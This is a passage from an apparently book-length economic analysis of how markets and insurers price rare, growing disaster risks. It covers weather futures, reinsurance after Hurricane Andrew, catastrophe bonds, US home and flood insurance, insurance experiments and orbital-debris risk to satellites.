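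### Betting on next month's weather

Traders in Chicago can bet directly on temperature. Summer contracts are based on "cooling degree days", the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, added up over a month. A day that averages 85°F adds 20 to the total. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July contract at 300 gains $600 if the month's total is 330. Winter contracts use degrees below 65°F in the same way.

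Schlenker and Taylor (2021), in *Market expectations of a warming climate*, studied the prices of weather futures for eight American cities from 2001 to 2020. They used prices from about four weeks before each month began, too early to forecast the month's weather, so the prices reflect only what traders think is normal. For each summer month, the expected number of cooling degree days rose by 2.4 a year. Weather stations recorded a rise of about 3 a year, and the difference could easily be chance. Winter prices also drifted towards milder weather.

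In a warming climate, traders who relied on the average of the past 30 years would be using a figure about 15 years out of date. At 3 extra degree days a year, that average would be about 45 too low, an error worth $900 on every contract. Anyone who noticed could profit until the price was corrected. Schlenker and Taylor found that trends in prices matched climate models better than they matched past weather at the same stations.

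The exception was the north-eastern cities, where prices implied that Februaries were getting colder. The climate models in the comparison hadn't predicted this, but newer research suggested that melting Arctic ice might push cold air south. Schlenker and Taylor see the prices as a sign that traders follow the latest science. Traders could also have been mistaken, because the weather stations hadn't recorded any such cooling.

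These contracts pay out within weeks, so their prices show that traders know how much the climate has already warmed, but not whether they would price the climate of 2050 correctly.

### Why some markets move early

Weather traders and bond buyers are mostly professionals, while most home buyers are amateurs. More experienced home buyers also discounted exposed homes more. But the buyers of AAA mortgage securities before 2008 were professionals, so expertise alone can't ensure that prices reflect risk.

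Scientists had published projections of sea-level rise and regional warming, so investors in climate-exposed assets only had to accept the figures and apply them. Bond yields and the prices of coastal homes owned by investors moved within a few years of the projections getting worse, while the sea rose by less than an inch. Mortgage investors before 2008 had no comparable warning, since most published forecasts were that house prices would keep rising. On this evidence, investors are better at acting on experts' warnings than at identifying dangers themselves.

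Quick feedback probably also helps markets price risk. A weather trader who is wrong loses money within two months, while a family may own a home in a flood zone for 30 years and never see a flood. But quick feedback isn't essential, since buyers of school bonds reacted to rising seas even though no district had defaulted because of them.

Another difference is who sets the price. A trader who thinks a weather contract is too expensive can sell it without owning one, so pessimists and optimists both influence the price, but nobody can sell a house short. Suppose five people bid for an exposed home, and four of them would take 10% off for the danger but the fifth has never thought about it. The fifth buys the house at nearly the full price. Consistent with this, Bernstein and colleagues found that in areas where homes were selling especially quickly, even buyers of second homes and rental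 properties got little or no discount for exposure. Most American homes attract only one bidder, so the price usually reflects that buyer's view of the danger, but in a boom it depends on the bidders who worry least.

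## Insurance and reinsurance premiums before and after disasters

Insurance premiums mostly jump after a large loss and drift down again in quiet years. One might expect them to rise as a danger grows, well before house prices react. Insurers study the danger with engineers and statisticians and lose money if they charge too little, while the price of a house may depend on a buyer who has never looked at a flood map.

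### How insurers price a catastrophe

An insurer that covers many houses in one region may not survive a big hurricane, so it buys reinsurance, which is insurance against its own large losses. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) describes a typical contract in which the reinsurer pays up to $100 million of the insurer's losses above $200 million from a single disaster.

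Suppose a hazard model gives a 5% yearly chance of a storm that uses up the whole $100 million, and ignore smaller storms. The expected loss is $5 million. Staff, brokers and models cost another $1 million. The reinsurer must be able to pay $100 million at short notice. It sells cover in many places that seldom have disasters in the same year, so suppose it holds $40 million of shareholders' money against this contract. This money is invested in safe bonds, but the shareholders want 10 percentage points a year more than the bonds pay, which adds $4 million. The premium comes to $10 million.

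Brokers usually quote the premium divided by the maximum payout, which they call the rate on line. In this example it is 10%, although the chance of a payout is 5%. Suppose the insurer also buys cover for losses between $300 million and $400 million, with a 3% chance of a payout and the same expenses and capital. The premium for that cover is $8 million, so the rate on line falls to 8%, but the insurer pays 2.7 times the expected loss instead of twice. Froot and O'Connell therefore measure price as the premium divided by the expected loss.

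The charge for capital is hard to justify. In the rare-disaster models, investors demand extra return for bearing losses that come when they are already poor. A Florida hurricane barely affects the wealth of investors around the world, so they should accept a premium little higher than the expected loss. The National Academies' *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025) puts reinsurers' capital at $750 billion, the same as its tentative figure for losses from a worst-case hurricane, and institutional investors' money at $80 trillion.

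In a comment printed with Froot and O'Connell's paper, Jeremy Stein explains why more of that money doesn't flow in. Raising money after a disaster is expensive because investors suspect that managers who sell new shares know of worse losses to come. Reinsurers could avoid this by building up an enormous reserve beforehand, but they may pay tax on the interest, and shareholders worry that managers with billions to spare will write bad policies.

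### Why premiums are different evidence from share prices

A reinsurance premium, unlike a share price, covers only a few kinds of loss in one year. Because insurers use hazard models, researchers can also compare the premiums insurers charge with the claims they expect to pay.

The main drawback of using premiums as evidence is that most contracts last only a year, so today's premium needn't reflect a danger that is still far off. The fair test is whether a premium matches the risk in the coming year. US home insurance premiums are even harder to interpret because state regulators can limit what insurers charge.

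### The jump after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and Louisiana in August 1992 and cost insurers about $20 billion. According to Canadian Underwriter, catastrophe reinsurance rates rose by 49.5% from 1992 to 1993. Many insurers couldn't buy as much cover as they wanted at any price. *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (1997) reports that the average American programme shrank from about $144 million of cover to $94 million by January 1993.

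Prices had been rising since the mid-1980s, but that rise also followed losses, from several windstorms in 1985–86 and Hurricane Hugo in 1989. By 1993 the price per dollar of expected loss was five to seven times its historical average. Froot and O'Connell also found that reinsurers in the 1970s and early 1980s sometimes charged less than the expected loss. That finding relies on hindsight, because the study estimated expected losses from records for 1949 to 1994, which include Hurricane Andrew. Catastrophes cost more from 1992 to 1994 than in the previous 43 years together, so a careful reinsurer in 1980 would have estimated a lower expected loss.

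The American reinsurance index rose again in the first half of 2022, by about 15%, its largest increase since 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, according to Insurance Insider's *Guy Carpenter property cat RoL index up 15% at mid-year*. American prices more than doubled between 2017 and 2024, a period with record losses from hurricanes and wildfires.

| Disaster | Approximate insured loss | Reinsurance prices afterwards |
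|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | $20 billion | Up 49.5% in a year |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $60–80 billion | Up by at least about 15% in 2006 |
| Hurricanes and wildfires from 2017, including Hurricane Ian in 2022 | $50 billion for Ian alone | American prices more than double by 2024 |
| Los Angeles wildfires, January 2025 | $35–40 billion | Down 12% a year later |

### Better knowledge or less money?

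Prices might rise after a disaster because insurers have learned that the danger is greater than they thought, or because claims have used up reinsurers' capital and made the remaining capital more expensive. These explanations predict different prices for cover against other dangers.

Suppose the reinsurer in the example sells one contract against hurricanes and an identical one against earthquakes, each for $10 million. If a hurricane then leads the reinsurer to raise its estimate of the yearly chance of such a storm from 5% to 7%, the hurricane contract should cost $2 million more and the price of the earthquake contract should stay the same. If the hurricane instead makes capital scarce, so that shareholders want 20 extra points rather than 10, both contracts should cost $4 million more.

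| | Hurricane cover | Earthquake cover |
|---|---|---|
| Before the storm | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reinsurers learn that hurricanes are likelier | $12 million | $10 million |
| Capital becomes scarce | $14 million | $14 million |

Froot and O'Connell applied this test to 489 contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged for 37 American insurers between 1970 and 1994. They estimated how often each kind of disaster strikes each region and how much it costs, then simulated 1,250 years of disasters to work out what each contract would have paid on average. They then checked whether, after a loss, prices rose more for contracts more exposed to that kind of loss.

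An insurer's exposure to a disaster made surprisingly little difference to how much its reinsurance prices rose afterwards. With exposure measured by region, a $10 billion disaster raised the price of every contract by about 19% over the next year, and an insurer with all its business in the stricken region paid only about 4% more than one with none. With exposure measured by type of disaster, the general price rise was about 40%, and exposure to the type that had struck had no detectable effect. Insurers also bought 5% to 16% less cover. After Hurricane Andrew, prices rose sharply even for insurers with no business in the south-east, and the contracts least exposed to hurricanes rose the most.

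Stein found the evidence from Hurricane Andrew especially persuasive but noted a weakness in the main estimates. Froot and O'Connell couldn't observe each contract's exposure, so they inferred it from the insurer's market share in each region. Such rough measures make exposure seem less important than it is, though Stein doubted that this explained the whole result. When Froot and O'Connell let the effect of exposure vary by region, they found somewhat stronger signs of learning.

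A harder objection is that Hurricane Andrew may have changed how reinsurers judged catastrophe risk in general. Froot (1999), in *Introduction to "The Financing of Catastrophe Risk"*, writes that the industry was by then discussing losses of $50 billion to $100 billion, which had been "unthinkable ten years ago." A reinsurer that had badly underestimated hurricanes might reasonably doubt its earthquake estimates too and charge more for both. The test would attribute those increases to a shortage of capital.

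Prices fell after 1994, even though the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January of that year. This favours the capital explanation, because a shortage of capital ends when investors bring in more, whereas a lasting lesson about danger should have kept prices high. Forgetting could also have lowered prices, as the fading flood discounts in Pitt County suggest, but by then reinsurers were pricing cover with hazard models that still accounted for past storms. I think capital explains most of the jump after Andrew and learning a smaller part, although one large storm is limited evidence.

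### Terrorism cover in 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made insurers more aware of terrorism risk and depleted their capital at the same time. PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Re 2002* (2002), an article by an economist at Guy Carpenter, reports that reinsurers had been covering terrorism essentially free of charge. The danger was already known, since a bomb had damaged the World Trade Center in 1993. After the 2001 attacks the market for terrorism cover "essentially evaporated", and a year later reinsurers were offering it only selectively. France and Germany had set up pools to provide cover.

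Only learning, or a new awareness of how little they knew, can explain why reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover in particular. They had no reliable model of terrorism, while models of storms and earthquakes had improved greatly since Hurricane Andrew. This is the clearest case of a neglected risk in the insurance record, because the price had been close to zero, too low to cover even a very small expected loss, let alone capital.

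Reinsurers also raised the price of natural-disaster cover in every region of the world in 2002, though a terrorist attack provides no new information about natural hazards. This rise fits the capital explanation, but the effect of capital is hard to isolate because rates had already been rising for two years. The increases varied. Japanese insurers paid 15% to 60% more for windstorm cover, depending partly on past losses, while many programmes that reinsurers already considered properly priced renewed at about the same price. New capital arrived faster than it had after Hurricane Andrew, which may have limited the rise.

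### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers invented the catastrophe bond after Hurricane Andrew to reach investors outside the reinsurance industry. Investors put up money in advance and receive interest, but they lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster occurs. If the bond pays 6 percentage points more than a safe one and the expected loss is 2% a year, the extra interest is three times the expected loss. These bonds are useful evidence because specialists estimate the expected loss separately from the price, so the two can be compared.

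*Property Insurance and Disaster Risk* (Keys and Mulder, 2024) reports that the ratio of spread to modelled expected loss roughly doubled between 2017 and 2024, at about the same pace as reinsurance prices. If the models were accurate, investors were charging twice as much for the same risk. But investors may have stopped trusting the models. If they believed the expected loss was 3%, a spread of 6 points would pay them only twice the expected loss. As with the bond in the first section, the price alone can't separate the loss investors expect from the extra return they demand for bearing the risk, though here the modelled loss gives a starting point.

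Catastrophe bonds also show how slowly capital moves. Pension funds and other large investors could easily absorb every hurricane loss on record, but only about $100 billion of their $80 trillion is in funds that bear catastrophe risk. When those specialised funds lose money, other investors don't immediately replace the lost capital. Similar limits to arbitrage can keep any price wrong for years.

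### American home insurance since 2014

Keys and Mulder also calculated more than 74 million home insurance premiums that American families paid from 2014 to 2024. Most borrowers make a single monthly payment that covers the loan, property tax and insurance, so the researchers subtracted the loan and tax and, for some loans, an estimate of mortgage insurance. The average premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28% after inflation.

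Higher rebuilding costs explain about 35% of the dollar increase in premiums, and a higher charge for disaster risk explains another 20%. Keys and Mulder used a single estimate of each ZIP code's disaster risk, made in 2023, and found that one standard deviation more risk added $220 to the yearly premium in 2017 and $615 in 2024. Premiums therefore pass the exposure test in every year, since homes in riskier places always cost more to insure, but the charge for the same estimated risk nearly tripled.

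To find out why, they compared places with similar expected losses but different patterns of loss. For example, two towns might each lose $1 million a year on average, one from scattered fires and the other only from hurricanes that devastate the whole state. An insurer needs more capital to cover the second town, so premiums there should depend more on the price of reinsurance.

Premiums in the second group of towns followed this pattern, slipping in the late 2010s when reinsurance became slightly cheaper and climbing after 2020 when it became expensive. By 2024 the rise in reinsurance prices had added about $425 a year to premiums in the most exposed tenth of ZIP codes, and it explained about 45% of the increase in the charge for disaster risk there. These comparisons allow for changes in how insurers price expected losses, so the result points to the cost of capital as the cause.

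Learning about risk seems to have contributed too. Among the most exposed ZIP codes, the reinsurance effect was $205 in the third with the smallest projected growth in hurricane and wildfire risk by 2053, and $515 in the third with the largest. Policies last one year, so their prices shouldn't include a charge for risk in 2053. Keys and Mulder suggest that recent fires convinced reinsurers that their models were already out of date in the places with the largest projected growth. If so, reinsurers responded to the growing danger only after paying for several years of losses.

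In 2024, homes in the most exposed tenth were worth about $43,900 less than they would have been without the higher premiums. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra $425 a year in premiums forever would justify a fall of only $8,500. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that buyers expected premiums to keep rising or took the increases as a warning about the danger itself.

### Premiums that governments hold down

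Insurers can't always pass on these costs. Keys and Mulder found little sign that higher reinsurance prices raised premiums in the states with the strictest price regulation. Premiums in those states may therefore understate the risk that insurers see.

Refusals to insure can be more informative than premiums. Between 2018 and 2023, insurers declined to renew 1.9 million home policies, according to data from a US Senate committee. By 2023, the rising cost of catastrophe risk had increased these refusals by about 30% in the most exposed tenth of counties. The increase was no larger in strictly regulated states than in others, possibly because insurers recovered some of the cost from customers in other states. If so, premiums in one state partly reflect the risk in another.

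Flood insurance is the largest American example of a price that governments set. Ordinary home policies exclude floods, and since 1968 a federal programme has sold most flood cover. For decades it based premiums mainly on a house's flood zone and elevation, and gave many older houses a discount. The programme had to borrow heavily from the Treasury after Hurricane Katrina. In October 2021 it began to base premiums on each house's own risk, including its distance from water and the cost of rebuilding it.

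US law limits yearly increases in federal flood insurance premiums to 18% for most homes. If a family pays $1,000 and the full price is $2,500, the premium takes six years to catch up, and longer if the danger keeps growing. During those years the premium rises even if the danger doesn't. Many homes at risk of flooding have no flood insurance, so their owners get no warning from premiums at all.

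International supervisors have argued that prices should reflect the risk. Möhr, Yong and Zweimueller (2025), in *Mind the climate-related protection gap*, note that reinsurance prices can be an important signal of danger and warn that governments may not keep subsidising premiums as losses mount. Reinsurance prices are largely free of such intervention, so they should be the best place to look for that signal.

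### Falling prices after the costliest wildfire

Reinsurance prices had just begun to fall when wildfires hit Los Angeles in January 2025. The fires cost insurers about $40 billion, more than any other wildfire in history, but Araullo (2026), in *Cat bond surge overpowers LA fires as reinsurance rates drop*, reports that prices kept falling. The table shows year-over-year changes in Guy Carpenter's rate-on-line indices, which Artemis tracks in *Guy Carpenter Global Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index* and *Guy Carpenter U.S. Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index*.

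| Contracts renewed up to | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | −6.6% | −6.2% |
| Mid-2025 | −8.1% | −6.7% |
| January 2026 | −12% | −12% |
| Mid-2026 | −16% | −16% |

The fall in 2026 is the steepest worldwide since the late 1990s. Other brokers' indices fell faster in January 2026, Gallagher Re's by 15% and Howden Re's by 14.7%, according to S&P Global. Florida insurers that renewed their reinsurance in June paid 15% to 20% less.

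Estimates of the danger rose as prices fell. According to Artemis, people in the industry called $100 billion of insured losses a year the "new normal" in 2023, but by 2025 the expected average was approaching $150 billion. The indices understate the gap between price and risk because they track the dollars insurers pay for the same programme of cover, without adjusting for growing risk. If the expected loss on a programme rises by 10% while its price falls by 16%, the price per dollar of expected loss falls by about 24%.

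This happened because reinsurers had plenty of money. In 2023 they made insurers bear more of the losses from each disaster before reinsurance pays. According to Asia Insurance Post, reinsurers therefore bore only 11% of insured catastrophe losses in 2025, compared with 20% before the change. They earned about 17% on their capital, and the industry's capital grew by 9%. Insured losses were also 18% below the recent average despite the fires, partly because the Atlantic hurricane season was quiet. Record sales of catastrophe bonds brought in more money, and Guy Carpenter's *Persisting soft reinsurance market conditions, capital growth, and product innovation* (2026) reports more than $61 billion of cover outstanding by mid-2026.

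Prices thus followed capital and reinsurers' own recent losses rather than the hazard. Reinsurers still distinguished between customers, since some insurers that had suffered losses paid more in January 2026 even though the average price fell. The decline doesn't prove that cover has become too cheap, because prices in 2024 were far above expected losses, and even after the decline the American index was about 62% higher than in 2017. But using the index to measure the hazard would suggest that the danger had fallen by more than a fifth since 2024.

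The next large rise in premiums probably requires a very large loss. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* calculates that the reinsurers it follows could absorb about $73 billion before their capital started to shrink. If they bore their usual fifth of losses, disasters would have to cost insurers about $365 billion in a year, three times the total for 2025, to reach that point. A single enormous hurricane could reach it at a lower total cost, because reinsurers would bear a larger share.

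Respondents to a Moody's survey thought property reinsurance prices would most likely fall a further 7.5% to 15% in 2027 (Evans, 2026). By November, reinsurers were facing cuts of 10% or more on 1 January (Green, 2026). In February 2026, John Donnelly of the broker Marsh also expected insurance rates generally to keep falling, "barring an extremely large catastrophe loss, or series of losses" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

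## Who buys cover against a rare loss: insurance records and laboratory experiments

After a disaster, reinsurers charge more and households buy more cover. Insurance sales usually depend on both demand and price, so a rise in sales can be hard to interpret. America's federal flood insurance is an exception, because for decades its premiums barely rose faster than inflation and floods did not affect them. A jump in sales in a flooded town must therefore have come from higher demand.

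### Flood policies after a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined records of nearly all American flood insurance policies from 1980 to 2007 with a list of presidentially declared flood disasters. Some towns are more likely to flood than others, but the timing of a flood is largely a matter of luck. He could therefore compare a town's insurance purchases after a flood with its usual purchases and with those elsewhere in the same state.

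The number of policies per person rose by about 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was too small to detect. The rise was small compared with the number of people without cover. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding are uninsured.

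Flood insurance purchases were flat in the years before a flood and jumped after it. The flat years don't show that people missed a warning, because nobody could have known which year the flood would come. The jump does need explaining, because homeowners could already consult flood maps and decades of records and would have learned very little about the odds from one more flood. They bought the same number of extra policies after cheap floods as after expensive ones.

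Some of the extra buyers lived in towns that hadn't flooded. Purchases rose by about 3% in towns that shared a local television market with a flooded one, and stayed higher for several years. Local stations in markets with a major flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Lenders' insurance requirements might explain purchases by flooded families, but they can't explain purchases in a dry town 100 miles away. Viewers responded no more strongly when the flooded county's history closely resembled their own, so they weren't drawing careful lessons about their own risk.

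### Forgetting, or moving away

Suppose two towns have each had five floods in 50 years, and the next year one floods again while the other stays dry. Families who give every year equal weight would put the yearly chance of a flood at 6 in 51 (11.8%) in the first town and 5 in 51 (9.8%) in the second, so the new flood adds 2.0 percentage points. If families instead gave each year 10% less weight than the year after it, they would have the equivalent of about ten years of records, and the new flood would add 10 points.

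| Years since the flood | Points added if every year counts equally | Points added if memory fades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

If all past floods get equal weight, a new flood has a small effect that hardly fades. Gallagher could observe policies but not beliefs, so he fitted many versions of both models to the purchases. The equal-weight model couldn't match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline, and the best fit always gave older floods less weight.

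Insurance purchases may fall back after a flood because newcomers who didn't experience it replace residents who did. The average county had a migration rate of 5.5% a year. If newcomers replaced that share of residents every year, about 40% of the population would have arrived since a flood nine years earlier. Gallagher showed that a model in which newcomers know only about floods since their arrival could also match the pattern. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Purchases fell back quickly in growing towns and stayed high in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers didn't differ significantly from counties with few. Turnover among traders could have a similar effect on market prices, which would fit Ferguson's tentative idea that investors stop worrying about a world war after about 25 years.

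Giving recent years more weight would make sense if the danger were changing. Gallagher assumed that flood risk was constant over the period and found no sign that floods clustered in time. But people who judge a slow-building risk by recent events will raise their estimates only after losses become more frequent.

Going without flood insurance isn't always a mistake. Most homeowners paid premiums 30% to 40% higher than the damage the programme expected, to cover its running costs. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, also point out that learning about the odds and the policies takes effort, so a family may reasonably decide that a rare loss isn't worth the trouble. Laboratory experiments can test this explanation because the researchers tell people the odds.

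### Insurance with known odds

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The chance of the loss ranged from 90% down to 1%. Average bids were close to the expected loss until the chance reached 1%. At that point the expected loss was 4 cents, and some people bid nothing while others bid much more than 4 cents.

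The split also appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40, and it persisted through 50 rounds. With a 1% chance of loss in each round, there is a 61% probability that no loss occurs in 50 rounds, so someone who bid nothing would usually have seen no reason to reconsider. Averages can hide such a split. If half the bidders offer nothing and the other half offer 80 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, the average bid equals the expected loss of 40 cents, although nobody bid that amount.

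*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with much more money at stake, in which many people still refused to pay anything for cover and many others offered surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers gave only vague odds, fewer people refused and the rest offered more, so vague odds probably don't explain why homeowners go without cover. But other insurance experiments haven't always found this split, so it may depend on how the experiment is set up.

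*Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes a web-based experiment that gave participants the chance of a hurricane and its cost, and assured them that neither would change. The choices of 63% of them were consistent with standard economic theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability and have a stable attitude to risk. On that theory, a hurricane shouldn't change anyone's decision, because it reveals nothing new. Yet Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki (2020) report in *Tail events, emotions and risk taking* that many people took out insurance after seeing a loss. They already knew the odds, so a loss can evidently change behaviour without changing what people know. The money was hypothetical, which weakens the result.

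### Learning the odds by trial

Outside the laboratory, people often have only their own experience to go on. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for money.

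One of the choices was effectively an offer of insurance. Students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of students who read the odds, but only 28% of those who sampled.

Most of the difference came from how little the students sampled. They typically pressed each button about seven times, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not coming up in seven tries. Of the 25 students who sampled this gamble, 12 saw the loss less often than its true frequency. All 12 took the gamble, compared with only six of the other 13. If the event had a 1% chance, 93% of people who tried seven times would never see it.

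People also gave rare events too little weight in experiments where they had seen them at their true frequency, which is evidence against some critics' view that this luck in sampling explains the whole difference. Hertwig and his colleagues found that recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event, mattered more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of the choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

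This may help explain why bond investors acted on published projections of sea-level rise, while families in flood zones, few of whom had learned of the risk before making an offer on a home, did much less. But investors don't always act on a stated probability. Lehman's analysts told their clients in writing that there was a 5% chance of a housing meltdown, and the price of insuring subprime bonds stayed low.

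### An asset that almost always pays

Corgnet and his colleagues gave people an asset that, like the bond, carried a small chance of disaster. In each of 300 rounds, it had a 99.34% chance of paying between 10 and 50 cents and a 0.66% chance of losing €10. To convince participants that the draws were fair, the researchers showed them a box of 302 tokens, two of which stood for the loss, and had one participant draw tokens by hand in another room. The asset was worth about 23 cents on average, but 30 cents to anyone who overlooked the possible loss.

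Participants bid for the asset, and a computer then drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the asset at the random price. Since a bid affects only whether people buy, not what they pay, their best strategy is to bid what they think the asset is worth.

People who saw the loss occur without owning the asset tended to lower their bids afterwards, much as viewers of flood news bought insurance, but those who owned it and lost money tended to raise theirs. Corgnet and his colleagues explain the higher bids with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people who are behind take more risks to get back to where they started.

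The rules of the experiment could also have encouraged this. Participants invested €12 they had earned earlier and a €10 loan, and those who went bankrupt didn't have to repay the loan in full. If someone lost €10 early, the researchers would have borne part of a second loss, so a higher bid would have been sensible. But the published version, *Negative Tail Events, Emotions and Risk Taking* (2024), reports that people raised their bids only if they showed emotional arousal, which the researchers measured through electrical changes in the skin. If people had been deliberately responding to the loan terms, calm participants should have raised their bids too.

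Emotion wasn't always harmful. Participants who were tense *before* each decision bid less and were less likely to go bankrupt. In sessions with many losses, they also earned more.

### Does trading correct the errors?

A market can price a risk correctly even when individual participants make mistakes. In *Experimental Markets for Insurance*, Camerer and Kunreuther (1989) set up a market in which some participants faced unlikely losses and others named their premiums for insuring them. Prices approached the expected loss over a wide range of probabilities and loss sizes, whether or not participants knew the exact odds. Insurers could lose customers to a competitor if they charged too much, and lost money if they charged too little.

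Competition had the opposite effect in the asset experiments. *Risk-Taking and Tail Events Across Trading Institutions* compares the random price with a market version in which the computer set the price from the other participants' bids. The best strategy was the same in both versions, but people reacted more strongly to rare losses in the market version. *Trading institutions, emotional arousal, and overbidding* (Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki, 2026) also found more overbidding and bubble-like prices in the market version of an investment task. The difference disappeared among people who showed no emotional arousal at the start.

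The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two kinds of market allow different trades. In the insurance market, someone who noticed that a premium was wrong could profit by offering a better one. Someone in the asset market who thought others were bidding too much could only refuse to buy, so nobody could profit by pushing the price down.

An experiment can show what causes a mistake, because researchers know the true odds and can change one thing at a time. Hertwig and his colleagues could attribute the gap between 64% and 28% to the way students learned the odds, whereas Gallagher had to infer beliefs from sales. But the amounts at stake are small (the 32-point loss was worth 64 cents), and many participants are students. The longest experiments run hundreds of rounds in a single session, so nobody pays premiums for years while clients lose patience, as in the theory of limits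 to arbitrage. They also keep the odds fixed, so they can't show how people respond to a danger that grows.

Companies may behave more sensibly than the students and households in these studies. The blog post *To increase efforts to dealt with catastrophic risks, shift responsibility from individuals* cites research in which a 10% price rise cut the terrorism cover that firms bought by 2.4% and their ordinary property cover by 2.9%. Firms therefore treated a rare catastrophe much like any other risk. Homeowners are far more sensitive to the price of catastrophe cover, and most don't buy it voluntarily.

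The effect of individual neglect on a price depends on who can trade. Suppose 70% of investors overlook the 2% chance of losing 60 on our bond and value it at 96.15, while the other 30% know the odds and value it at 95.00.

| Market for the bond | Price | Share of the danger in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Informed investors can sell short without limit | 95.00 | All |
| All investors have equal funds and trade in proportion to the error they see | 95.81 | 30% |
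| Nobody can sell short, and the unaware investors can afford every bond | 96.15 | None |

A survey finding that 70% of investors ignore the danger would be consistent with all three prices. But if insurers know the odds and compete, they will charge about 1.2 plus their costs to cover the same loss, however many bondholders ignore the danger. The bondholders who ignore it will go uninsured. Widespread neglect can therefore leave an insurance premium accurate while the asset it covers is overpriced.

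## Orbital debris and the price of satellite insurance

Most satellite operators don't buy insurance, although they know the danger of collisions well, unlike most families in flood zones. SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink internet network, steers its satellites away from other objects hundreds of thousands of times a year but doesn't usually insure them. The danger has grown visibly for decades, so satellite insurance is a good test of whether premiums rise with a slow-building risk.

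### How debris builds up

Launches leave dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments in orbit. Roughly 30,000 of the 46,000 objects counted in *About 46,000 objects are now tracked around Earth* (Brown, 2026) are something other than working satellites. Most satellites are in low orbit, less than 2,000 kilometres up, where they circle the Earth in about 90 minutes. Objects there typically collide at about 10 kilometres a second, which can break them into thousands of pieces. In 2007 China blew up one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and in 2009 an American Iridium communications satellite hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. Fragments from both events still make up much of the debris at around 800 kilometres.

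Drag from the thin upper atmosphere gradually pulls objects down, more slowly at greater heights. If collisions create fragments faster than drag removes them, each collision makes the next more likely, even if nobody launches anything else. This is a collision cascade, or Kessler syndrome, named after Don Kessler, the NASA scientist who described it in 1978. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which orbits above 600 to 800 kilometres have already passed this threshold, and a newer estimate that Starlink's main orbits, at about 550 kilometres, have too. A cascade would still take decades to centuries to develop.

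Thiele and colleagues calculate how often objects would collide by treating them like molecules in a gas:

collisions per day = ½ × density² × target area × speed × volume

The density is squared because, when the number of satellites doubles, each one also meets twice as many others. If nobody steered, two satellites in Starlink's busiest band would pass within 10 metres of each other about every 11 days. With twice as many satellites, they would do so about every three days.

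### Two measures of the danger

Thiele and colleagues extended this calculation to all of low orbit. The result, which they called the CRASH Clock, is the average time until a possible collision if every satellite suddenly stopped steering, for example because of a solar storm or a software failure.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours without steering |
|---|---|---|
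| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The clock's value depends on what counts as a possible collision. Counting only passes within 4.8 metres gives 23 days for June 2025 instead of 5.5, but it also gives 701 days for 2018, so the decline is still steep. The clock measures how much depends on operators never making a mistake. Recamara, in *Who owns the sky?*, describes it as the time left before collisions start to cascade, but Thiele and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't measure that.

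The other common measure is how often operators manoeuvre their satellites to avoid collisions. Starlink satellites made 144,404 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and 148,696 in the next six. In the six months to May 2026 they made 207,152, SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites.

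The rise in manoeuvres is hard to read as a sign of danger, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, because SpaceX had lowered its threshold for moving satellites by the first half of 2025. It now moves a satellite if the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had avoided a chance of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average. The true number is probably higher, because some of the approaches must have been much more dangerous, but the number of manoeuvres mostly reflects SpaceX's caution and the size of its fleet.

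### What the policies cover

Launch insurance pays if the rocket fails or the satellite doesn't work once in orbit. Operators often buy it as "launch plus one", which also covers the first year in orbit. After that they can buy in-orbit cover a year at a time, which typically includes collisions with debris, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. These policies pay for the satellite itself but not revenue lost during an outage.

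Liability cover pays for damage that a satellite does to others. American law doesn't require it in orbit, and few operators buy it, according to Chris Kunstadter, who insured satellites for 40 years. He gave his account in Gallagher's *Space Insurance Market Update Q2 2025* (2025). (This Gallagher is an insurance broker, not the economist who studied flood policies.)

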